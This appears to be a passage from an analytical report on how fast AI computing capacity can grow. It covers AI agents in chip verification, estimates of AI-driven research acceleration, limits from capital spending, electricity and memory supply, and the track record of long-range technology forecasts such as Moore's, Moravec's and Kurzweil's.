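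Several research groups now let language models do this work. In *AgentDV* (2026), an agent writes tests, runs the simulator and uses the coverage results to improve the tests. In the developers' own evaluation, the agent achieved an average pass rate of 80.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a set of public circuit blocks, and 100% on four of them. With Llama and Qwen models the average was about 60%, so a better general-purpose model helped a great deal even though it wasn't built for chips.

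A pass rate also doesn't measure how many real errors the tests would catch, which is what a chip company most needs to know. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) recommends planting errors in a design and counting how many the generated tests find. It treats working code as only a minimum requirement. The survey also concludes that verification tasks that require a model to operate design tools remain difficult.

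That conclusion is based on CVDP, a benchmark that Nvidia researchers published in 2025. The best models at the time solved at most 34% of its code-writing problems on the first attempt. Models have improved quickly since then, so that figure is probably out of date.

Most tests also use designs far smaller than a chip. *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026) compares four popular benchmarks, the largest of which has 156 problems, each a single module. ChipBench, from January 2026, includes designs with several connected parts but has only 45 problems. A real processor has thousands of modules, and many of the most expensive errors appear only when the modules work together.

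Chip companies can already buy such agents. Cadence and Siemens both announced products for design and verification in February 2026. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists these products alongside newer benchmarks for repairing real hardware errors. But none of the results above compares complete chip projects with and without agents, so it is not yet possible to say whether the 14 months in the timetable have become 12 or seven.

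### AI research more widely

AI companies have measured more of their own work, mostly in software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. In one comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, but the company found no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

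These results can all be true because more code isn't the same as more progress, people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, got lower estimates of 1.4 to 2 times when it surveyed a wider group of technical workers.

OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much AI its researchers use. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from a later OpenAI report showing that the typical researcher's use of AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. A company wouldn't spend that much on something useless, but spending can grow much faster than results.

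An outside test that measured results found a much smaller effect. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, people had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or some 5,600 hours in total, which is around three years of work for one person. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. The test predates OpenAI's release of its strongest model in September.

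Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combined such figures to estimate whether AI research could keep accelerating with the same people and computers. In simplified notation, their condition is

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

Here r is the returns to research, this time for software. The economists take it to be about 1, since research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year. The variable e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability, and c is the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of 2.72. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate c at 6.5. So e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

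To estimate e, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI made no difference to productivity at the start and quadrupled it by the end, as Anthropic's staff believed, then

$$e = \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

That is well short of 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The 4x gain is probably too high, and it applies to people's work, but research also needs computing time for experiments. With a gain of 2x, e would be only about 4%.

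The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they cite is that training efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so 9% would exceed it but 4% would not. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise, because the step from one good coding agent to the next probably helps researchers more than the step from one weak chatbot to another. In METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

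### Which feedback adds computing capacity?

All of this could speed up AI without increasing the world's computing capacity. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. Forethought thinks companies will probably automate the software loop first and chip production last. The software loop also has the shortest delay, the time it takes to train a new model, while chip production has the longest, the time it takes to build a new factory.

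Google's faster kernel is part of the software loop, as is most of what Anthropic and OpenAI have measured. Computing capacity grows only when better chip technology improves each new chip's performance or when factories make more chips.

Even a large advance in chip technology takes time to affect total computing capacity. Suppose that installed capacity would otherwise grow 2.5x a year, and that AI finds a design that doubles the performance of every chip made from now on. After one year, installed capacity would be 4 times its starting level instead of 2.5 times, and after two years 11.5 times instead of 6.25. As the advantage approaches a factor of two, growth returns to 2.5x a year. To keep k higher, AI would have to keep finding improvements of this size.

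So far, AI's published successes in hardware are in circuits and layouts. The returns to research of about 5, which made full automation look so dramatic in the previous section, come mostly from fitting more transistors on a chip. That depends on materials, machines and factory experiments, where AI has far fewer published successes. In 2023 Nvidia said its processors could calculate a mask for chip production in an eight-hour shift instead of two weeks, but wafers still spend months in the factory.

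Software can still raise computing capacity indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in a larger version of their model, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. They expect this feedback to be slower than the feedback through software alone, and they haven't yet estimated its strength.

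## How long can spending, chip production and electricity keep growing?

Companies add computing capacity by buying better chips and by buying more of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues, found that both contributed about equally to the growth in performance from 2019 to 2025, based on 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating. But the cost per chip rose by about 19% a year, so bigger budgets account for about two thirds of that growth.

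Government supercomputers show how much budgets matter. Governments could buy much the same chips as companies, but their leading systems (including universities') grew 1.9x a year, while companies' grew 2.7x. By 2025 the most expensive government machines had cost about $600 million each, compared with about $7 billion for Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

Budgets can't grow this fast forever. If s is the share of world output that goes into computing, then spending is s times world output, and

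$$k_{\text{spending}} = k_{\text{output}} + k_s$$

World output grows by about 3% a year after inflation. Spending on computing can grow faster than that only while its share of output rises, and that share can't exceed 100%. In the long run the share's growth rate, k_s, is therefore zero, and spending grows no faster than the economy. The number of chips can't grow faster than the economy either, unless each chip gets cheaper.

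### Nine years to the whole of world output

After their first-quarter results in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, by the Financial Times's count. That was 77% more than in 2025. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so at this growth rate the four companies would spend all of it after

$$t = \frac{\ln(120 / 0.725)}{\ln 1.77} = \frac{5.11}{0.571} \approx 9 \text{ years}$$

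or in about 2035. If world output itself grows by 5% a year in current dollars, they would need about one more year.

The trend would have to break much earlier. Even with that 5% growth, the four companies would spend 1% of world output in 2027, 8% in 2031 and a quarter in 2033, about the share the world now invests in housing, roads, factories and everything else. Epoch AI estimates that US investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks had already reached 1.4% of US output in early 2026, twice its share before the AI boom.

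At present, the k of spending (0.57) and the k of price-performance (0.40) add up to 0.97. This is close to Epoch AI's 2.5x a year for AI chip sales (k = 0.92), although the match is partly luck, since capital spending also pays for buildings and ordinary servers. When spending grows only with the economy, 0.57 becomes 0.03:

| Growth of spending | Growth of price-performance | k (per year) | Doubling time |
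|---|---|---|---|
| 77% a year | 49% a year | 0.97 | 9 months |
| 3% a year | 49% a year | 0.43 | 19 months |
| 3% a year | 37% a year | 0.34 | 2 years |
| 3% a year | follows Wright's law | 0.045 | 15 years |

According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, the 37% is another Epoch AI figure for AI chips. At that rate, capacity would double about every two years, the old pace of Moore's law.

The last row is much worse because, under Wright's law, price-performance also improves more slowly when buyers' budgets grow more slowly. If AI chips keep their recent learning rate (w = 0.33), k settles at 0.03/(1 − w), or 0.045. The real figure would probably be higher, since chip makers can improve chips without producing more of them. But their research budgets also depend on sales, so 0.43 looks optimistic as a permanent rate.

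### Spending overtakes cash flow

Until recently, the largest data-centre companies paid for their investments with the cash their businesses brought in. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared operating cash flow with capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Since early 2023, cash flow had grown by about 23% a year and capital spending by 70%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Fitting the trends from different starting dates moved that estimate by about three months either way.

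The forecast was about right, and perhaps slightly late. Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment site, says capital spending overtook operating cash flow in the second quarter. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that the five companies had $556.9 billion of capital spending and $542.9 billion of operating cash flow from January to September. A year earlier, their cash flow exceeded their capital spending by $143.5 billion. Cash flow has since risen by 29%, faster than the trend, but capital spending has doubled.

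Epoch AI's projected dates for individual companies were too late for Alphabet and Meta. Free cash flow in the table below is operating cash flow minus capital spending.

| Company | When spending would exceed cash flow, on trend | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | already exceeded it | spent $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026, with cash flow of $32 billion |
| Amazon | about mid-2026 | free cash flow of −$33.5 billion in the third quarter |
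| Alphabet | early 2027 | negative from the second quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | still positive, at $18.6 billion |

The Oracle figures are from Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). Those for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Cai and Sriram (2026) report in *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* that the quarter was Alphabet's first negative one in 22 years as a public company.

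The companies first freed up cash by buying back fewer shares. Buybacks fell by 83% to $13.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, Murugaboopathy reports, so there is little left to cut. Now they mostly borrow. The five issued $136 billion of debt in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives. Some also sell shares. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports that Meta plans to raise $97.5 billion this way.

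If Epoch AI's two growth rates continued, with spending and cash flow both starting at about $720 billion a year, the companies would have to raise about $340 billion next year and nearly $1 trillion the year after. If investors provided none of this money, spending could grow only as fast as cash flow (k = 0.21). Adding the growth in price-performance gives k = 0.61, so the capacity sold each year would grow 1.8x instead of 2.5x, which is still faster than Moore's law.

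People who follow the industry disagree about how close this limit is. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030. Together these imply nearly $7 trillion of investment. The article introduces a panel with three companies that rent out AI chips. These companies have to raise money to buy the chips, so they naturally worry about capital.

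By contrast, Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, based on a study of how Anthropic pays for its chips. Banks, insurers and private lenders provide the money upfront, Anthropic commits to years of payments, and suppliers such as Broadcom and Google take on part of the risk as guarantors. Lenders seem willing to do this. The evidence is good for the next year or two but weaker for a longer period, because the guarantors earn their money in the same industry. If demand for AI fell, the borrower and its guarantors would get into trouble at the same time.

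### Electricity and grid connections

A company can order chips faster than it can connect them to a power supply. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic. Its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with about 946 at Colossus 2 in Tennessee and 824 at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

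*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading system would need 600 megawatts in mid-2026, 2 gigawatts in mid-2028 and 9 gigawatts in 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Builders are ahead of that trend, as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2.3 gigawatts by mid-2028. Pilz and his co-authors expected power to become the main constraint, since no industrial site has ever needed 9 gigawatts. They thought companies would respond by training models across several sites. That would reduce the power needed at each site, but there would still have to be enough power stations to supply them all.

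Current plans fall short of the recent pace of growth. The power capacity of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, but the planned increase from New Carlisle's present capacity to Fairwater's in spring 2028 would be one doubling in about 16 months. Developers could still announce larger projects, but few would be ready by then, because sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, according to Epoch AI.

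Computing capacity should grow faster than power because newer chips do more computing per watt. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. Sites with more than three times that capacity should bring the largest site's capacity back to its trend by early 2028. Epoch AI adds that projects are more likely to finish late than early.

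Power plant construction is harder to speed up. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, said in December 2025 that it had orders into 2029. It planned to raise production from 20 gigawatts a year in 2026 to 24 in 2028, growth of only about 10% a year. The same month, PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states, secured 6.6 gigawatts less generating capacity than it wanted for the year beginning in mid-2027. Some companies install turbines next to the data centre to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but they still have to wait for the turbines.

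Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is much less worried. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an online summary of his views, he thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year with gas generators, restarted nuclear plants and a better grid. Finance.ua says the four companies could spend a total of $740 billion in 2026. That would pay for about 15 gigawatts at Huang's upper estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, or about 23 at the roughly $32 billion per gigawatt that New Carlisle cost on Epoch AI's figures. Patel's 20 gigawatts would be about enough to power what that money could build.

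However, adding 20 gigawatts every year is linear growth. If AI chips start at 30 gigawatts, their power supply grows by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. If chip sales and efficiency kept growing at their current rates, power use would nearly double each year. Even if Patel is right that there will be no power crisis, k would fall unless the yearly additions keep growing.

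Governments can also choose to slow growth, even if there are enough turbines. Texas paused data-centre connections in 2026, and other states could do the same if residents object to higher bills or new power lines. Companies can also hold back, for reasons such as safety or pressure from shareholders. These decisions are hard to forecast. If building catches up after a pause, the pause only delays capacity, but a permanent cap would reduce the maximum capacity that could be reached.

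### Memory, packaging and factories

Patel expects memory and the most advanced processors to become the main constraints by 2030, ahead of American electricity. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a gigabyte of it takes about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. As AI companies buy more of it, less factory capacity remains for the memory used in phones and computers.

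SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. Two months later, its competitor Micron said it expected the memory shortage to last beyond 2026 and its first new factory in Idaho to start producing wafers in mid-2027. A new factory takes time to reach full output, so the shortage probably won't ease much before 2028.

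Manufacturers then join the memory to the processor, in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips by mounting both on a shared piece of silicon with very fine wiring. Analysts estimated that TSMC could package about 75,000 wafers a month this way at the end of 2025 and expected that to rise to between 115,000 and 130,000 by the end of 2026, an increase of 53% to 73%. In 2024 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, hoped the shortage would ease in 2026, but in late 2025 he still called AI capacity very tight.

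Processor factories have the longest delay between investment and output. In January 2026 TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, roughly a third more than in 2025. Wei said this would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, and that the company was investing for 2028 and 2029. TSMC also forecast that its revenue from AI processors would grow 55% to 60% a year from 2024 to 2029. With a k of about 0.45 for this revenue and 0.40 for price-performance, capacity sold would grow 2.3x a year through 2029, slightly below the current rate.

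Independent estimates are less certain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites a study that found chip production could grow 1.3x to 2x a year until 2030. Estimates of current production also differ, so output in 2030 could be anywhere from 7.4 million to 144 million chips. The two million chips projected for the largest supercomputer would be 27% of the lower figure and 1% of the higher one. If 16-bit performance per chip keeps growing at the AI chip average of 1.38x a year, total capacity sold would grow 1.8x to 2.8x a year.

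### Will growth slow from 2027?

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One reason to expect this is that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing capacity faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it, which can't continue forever. Epoch AI expects it to continue in 2026, but once their share stops rising, their capacity can grow only as fast as the total. Speeding up the total would take "dramatic economic changes", because capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year.

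Stock analysts also expected a slowdown. In July, according to Khaleej Times, their estimates implied that the five companies' yearly capital spending would rise by $534 billion from 2025 to 2027, while operating cash flow would rise by $340 billion. The companies spent roughly $450 billion in 2025 and analysts expected about $730 billion for 2026, so spending would grow by only about a third in 2027. With the usual 0.40 for price-performance, the capacity bought would double in a year instead of growing 2.5x.

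But the same analysts had been badly wrong about 2026. In January they expected the companies to spend about $485 billion that year, less than 10% more than in 2025. By July they had raised the figure by half. Early signs for 2027 also suggest growth. Cai and Sriram report that Alphabet plans to spend significantly more than this year's $195–205 billion, and one investor they quote worries that the figure could reach $300 billion. SpaceX, which now owns the Colossus sites, plans to spend $278 billion on them in 2027, according to Finance.ua, after investing a total of $88 billion this year. Some of that spending may well be delayed, but a plan of that size is hard to reconcile with a sharp slowdown in 2027.

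Those who expect growth to continue also point to revenue. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and customers had signed contracts for another $561 billion. Alphabet expects to collect more than 55% of that within two years, an average of at least $154 billion a year, compared with about $123 billion a year at the cloud business's current rate. The contracts secure some growth, but continued doubling would need many new ones. Investors were unimpressed, partly because Google's search advertising grew more slowly as people used its AI answers instead.

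Advisor Perspectives argues that negative cash flow is a normal stage of an investment cycle. Demand still exceeds capacity, and as more data centres open, the companies should earn more and be able to moderate their spending. That would be good for shareholders, but it would also slow the growth of computing capacity. Financial Express reports that JPMorgan forecasts global AI infrastructure spending of $900 billion in 2026 and $5.5 trillion by 2030. The second figure is probably the total for the five years from 2026 to 2030, in which case spending would grow by only about 10% a year. If it is for 2030 alone, spending would grow by about 57% a year.

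The best argument for several more years of fast growth is the size of the market AI could reach. Workers earn about half of world output, or $60 trillion a year. If AI companies earned a tenth of that by doing some of the work, their $6 trillion a year would cover about eight times the four companies' 2026 spending. If spending kept growing 77% a year, it would reach that level in less than four years, around 2030. AI would have to become useful enough by then to earn this revenue, and lenders would have to finance the data centres before the revenue arrived.

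After that, spending could keep growing quickly only if AI made the whole economy grow faster. If world output grew by 30% a year, the rate that Ho's two co-authors call explosive, spending could grow with k = 0.26 without taking a larger share of output. Adding 0.40 for price-performance gives k = 0.66, so capacity would double about every 13 months, compared with about nine today.

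## How far ahead can the trend be trusted?

Spending plans and factory schedules cover only the next few years. To forecast computing capacity beyond that, people have to extend a past growth rate, and they need to estimate how wrong the result could be.

### Putting an error on an extrapolation

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated such errors from the price histories of dozens of technologies. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost C falls by a fixed amount k each year, plus or minus a random shock n:

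$$\ln C_t = \ln C_{t-1} - k + n_t$$

This is a random walk with drift. After a bad year, a forecaster using a straight trend line expects prices to return to the line, but in a random walk the setback is permanent, so the next forecast starts from the new, higher price.

Suppose the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of σ, and the forecaster estimates k from m yearly changes. For a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error in ln C is

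$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, whose variances add up over τ years. The second comes from error in the estimate of k. Past shocks give that estimate a variance of σ²/m, and the same error applies to every year of the forecast. A longer record reduces only the second term. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so uncertainty about k contributes more than future shocks when the forecast covers more years than the record.

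In real data, a good year tends to follow a good year and a bad year a bad one. Farmer and Lafond describe this with a parameter θ (unrelated to the θ in the research production function), which changes the variance to

$$\sigma^2\left[v + \frac{2\theta}{1+\theta^2}\left(v - \frac{v}{m} - 1\right)\right], \qquad v = \tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

They tested the model by making forecasts from past dates, using only the previous six years of prices, and comparing them with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts if θ is 0.63. Forecasts based on longer price records were also more accurate, as they should be if k is fairly stable.

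The test made the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which ones to drop. Beyond 11 years, progress also seemed slower than predicted, although few price histories were long enough to check this.

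### Ten and twenty years of computing

The first three rows of the table use Farmer and Lafond's parameters for computer hardware. The ranges extend two standard deviations either way, which gives about 95% coverage.

| Technology | Record | k | σ | Gain per dollar after 10 years | Gain per dollar after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 years | 0.50 | 0.24 | 150x (15x to 1,500x) | 22,000x (590x to 820,000x) |
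| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 years | 0.45 | 0.38 | 90x (2.3x to 3,500x) | 8,100x (25x to 2.6 million x) |
| Hard disks | 20 years | 0.58 | 0.32 | 330x (12x to 9,400x) | 110,000x (420x to 28 million x) |
| AI chips | 9 years | 0.40 | 0.32 | 55x (1.1x to 2,800x) | 3,000x (2.8x to 3.1 million x) |

The last row is rougher. Its k comes from the two Nvidia chips of 2016 and 2025, which is enough because the method estimates k from only the first and last prices. Two prices aren't enough to estimate how much k varies from year to year, so σ comes from the relationship σ ≈ 0.02 + 0.76k, which Farmer and Lafond found across all their technologies. Technologies that improve faster are also less predictable.

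With only nine years of price data, the method can barely rule out a decade without any progress in AI chips. That is too pessimistic for the next few years, because Nvidia has already announced its next chips. Farmer and Lafond expect that data on production, research or patents would improve their forecasts.

The ranges look narrower when expressed as growth rates. For transistors, they correspond to an average k between 0.27 and 0.73 over ten years and between 0.32 and 0.68 over twenty. The average becomes more certain over time because good and bad years cancel out. But the remaining error compounds, so the total gain becomes less certain.

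### Time or production?

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues compared several forecasting formulas using records of 10 to 39 years for 62 technologies. They tested Wright's law, the generalised Moore's law, and formulas that used yearly production or combined two variables.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law did nearly as well, though the gap widened slightly at long horizons. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

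Their forecast for solar power illustrates the typical error. Using data up to 2009, they expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five. These are expected errors, so a 95% range would be wider.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues repeated the comparison with 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) and again found little difference. As Sahal's derivation implies, the two laws can't be told apart while production grows exponentially. Both tests also used actual future production figures for the Wright's law predictions, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. To use Wright's law for chips in 2035, someone would first have to forecast how many chips companies will make by then.

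### When k changes for good

In all these calculations, k is a constant, and only its value is uncertain. Extending the transistor row to 50 years gives an average k between 0.36 and 0.64. That range is narrow for a field in which k rose from 0.10 to 0.30 and then to at least 0.47 within a century, according to Jim Gray's figures.

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break. They argue that the 53 price histories contain several breaks, so the measured errors already include the effect, and that breaks are not so large or common that forecasting becomes impossible. The breaks may also explain why they needed a θ of 0.63 to match the errors, when the individual price histories suggested about 0.25. Their argument is fair for horizons up to 20 years, but the test contains no information about breaks over a 50-year horizon.

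Computer memory is an example of a lasting change, because its growth slowed twice without recovering in between. Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, quote a textbook account of DRAM chips. Their capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades (k = 0.46), then doubled every two years from 1998 (k = 0.35), and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010 (k = 0.17).

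Hard disk prices directly test the table's forecasts. In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories and prices rose. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that prices had stayed fairly flat since then. The storage company Backblaze paid about 11 cents per gigabyte in 2009 and 1.4 cents in 2022, roughly an 11-fold improvement after inflation. A forecaster using the table's parameters in 2009 would have expected a 1,900-fold improvement, and at least a 33-fold improvement with 95% confidence. One miss doesn't refute a 95% range, but a fall in k would produce a miss in this direction.

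Forecasters can also build a slowdown into the model, as Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) did in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* for technologies that spread along an S-curve. Allowing for a ceiling makes the forecast more realistic but still leaves a wide range. Their 90% range for the world's solar electricity in 2050 is 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold difference.

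### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 Gordon Moore wrote that the number of components on the cheapest-per-component chip had doubled every year, and that he saw no reason why the rate would not stay "nearly constant for at least 10 years". That meant about 65,000 components by 1975. (Many later accounts, including one by MIT News, give his figure as a doubling every 18 months, which would have meant only a hundredfold increase in those ten years instead of a thousandfold one.)

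By 1975 a new memory chip had roughly 65,000 components, while Intel's main processor at the time, the 8080, had only about 5,000 transistors. Moore's forecast therefore came true for the most complex chips, which he had in mind, but not for processors alone.

In 1975 Gordon Moore revised his forecast for the number of components on a chip. He expected the number to keep doubling every year until about 1980, and every two years after that. Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 had 29,000 transistors, and one piece of silicon in Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 104 billion. That is 21.8 doublings in 46 years, or one every 2.1 years, which is close to the rate Moore forecast.

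Moore's forecast was less accurate for density. The Blackwell silicon has about 24 times the area of the 8086, so transistors per square millimetre doubled only every 2.7 years. Moore had counted larger chips as part of the trend, but they can't get much larger, because the machines that print them can expose only a limited area at once. Growth since 2012 has already slowed to one doubling every 3.1 years.

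### Moravec and the price of a brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that computers as powerful as the brain would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He estimated the brain's power from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so it would need about a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its power at 100 trillion instructions per second.

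Adjusted for inflation, $1,000 in 1998 is nearly $2,000 in 2025, the list price of Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card. The card can do about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 32-bit numbers, so Moravec's forecast of 10¹⁴ came true almost exactly. An ordinary processor at that price does something like 10¹² instructions per second, a hundredth of his target. It seems fair to count the graphics card, since Moravec credited the chess computer Deep Blue with 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second) for its special chess chips, although its general-purpose power was about 1,000 MIPS.

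The second half of the forecast, about memory, failed. Moravec thought that a useful computer needs about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, a ratio that had held throughout the history of computing, and that the brain stores about 100 million megabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about 1/3,000 of the brain's capacity by his estimate.

Moravec's earlier forecasts, which he described in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), did worse. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he argued that the million-fold gap between computers and the brain could be closed within ten years, assuming spending on the scale of the Apollo programme. Nobody offered that funding. In the mid-1980s he lowered the budget to $10,000 and expected it to buy 10 trillion operations per second by 2020 or 2030. That forecast was too cautious, since a $1,200 graphics card could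 do this by 2016.

His estimate of the brain's power also rose, from one trillion operations per second to ten trillion and then a hundred trillion. This affected his forecast surprisingly little, because if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a target ten times higher delays the date by only five years. His more serious error in the 1970s was misjudging how much people would pay.

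### Kurzweil's thousand dollars

Kurzweil's forecasts were bolder. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations per second in 2009 and the power of a human brain in 2019. He put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's estimate. Two years later he moved the human-brain date to about 2023.

The forecast for 2009 came true for graphics cards, some of which did more than two trillion operations per second for under $400. A good desktop processor did less than a tenth of a trillion. The brain forecast failed on every reasonable measure, as the same RTX 5090 shows:

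| What counts as a calculation | RTX 5090, per second | Compared with Moravec's target | Compared with Kurzweil's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit operation | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ | just reached | 190 times too slow |
| One 4-bit operation | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 17 times faster | 12 times too slow |

If price-performance keeps growing at k = 0.40, closing a 12-fold gap would take about six years, and closing a 190-fold gap about 13. Kurzweil would then have been wrong by one or two decades, depending on the measure.

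The difference between Kurzweil and Moravec comes from Kurzweil's higher target and the growth rate he assumed. To go from a trillion calculations in 2009 to 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2019, price-performance would have had to grow 20,000-fold in ten years, a k of 0.99. That is faster than in any period on Gray's chart. Kurzweil expected k to keep rising, but it didn't.

Another of his projections failed for a different reason. His 2005 book took future clock speeds from the chip industry's 2002 roadmap, and Muehlhauser and Rieber note that actual speeds fell far short. The people who knew most about chips hadn't foreseen the break in the trend either.

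### False alarms

Many experts have predicted the end of this growth too early. Moravec describes two waves of such warnings. In the mid-1970s, when chips held about ten thousand components, experienced engineers wrote that the smallest details were approaching the wavelength of the light used to print them, that chips would soon produce too much heat, and that radiation would corrupt the memory cells. Manufacturers switched to light with shorter wavelengths, lowered the voltage and found better packaging materials, and progress sped up.

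In 1996, scientific magazines and newspapers warned that progress in computing might end within a decade, because factories were about to cost a billion dollars and transistors were getting so small that electrons would leak through them. TSMC now spends more than 20 times as much on a factory, and transistor counts have kept growing.

Moravec's explanation is that engineers who perfect an existing process know its problems well but pay less attention to the alternatives in research laboratories. When the need became urgent, companies spent enough to turn those alternatives into products. This is a good reason to distrust a list of obstacles, even from an expert, but it is less useful for predicting which alternative will succeed. In 1998 Moravec favoured switches that use the wave nature of single electrons, but almost three decades later chips still use silicon transistors.

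The warnings of 1996 were also partly right, because leakage and heat did end the growth of clock speeds about a decade later. People remember the warnings as mistaken because transistor counts, the measure in Moore's law, kept rising.

A long list of false alarms is also weak evidence that a trend will continue. Suppose a trend lasts 50 years, and every year someone predicts that it will end within ten. After 40 years, every prediction that has come due has been wrong, although the trend has only ten years left.

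### Five, twenty and fifty years

So the record supports both sides, and how much weight each deserves depends on how far ahead we look. Gray's chart shows two changes of rate between 1890 and 1999, and the slower growth since then may be a third. If so, the rate has changed about once every 45 years. If a change is equally likely in any year, the chance of avoiding one is about 90% over the next five years, 64% over the next twenty, and 33% over the next fifty. Three changes are too few for a precise estimate, but the chance clearly falls a lot between five years and fifty.

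For forecasts up to five years ahead, a forecaster should use the plain trend line for price-performance. If k fell tomorrow by 0.17, as it did for energy efficiency after 2000, price-performance after five years would be 2.3 times lower than expected. That break would hardly stand out from ordinary random variation, which over five years amounts to a factor of 4.5 either way even for transistors, with their long and steady record. Predicting a break within five years requires specific evidence, such as a delayed manufacturing process.

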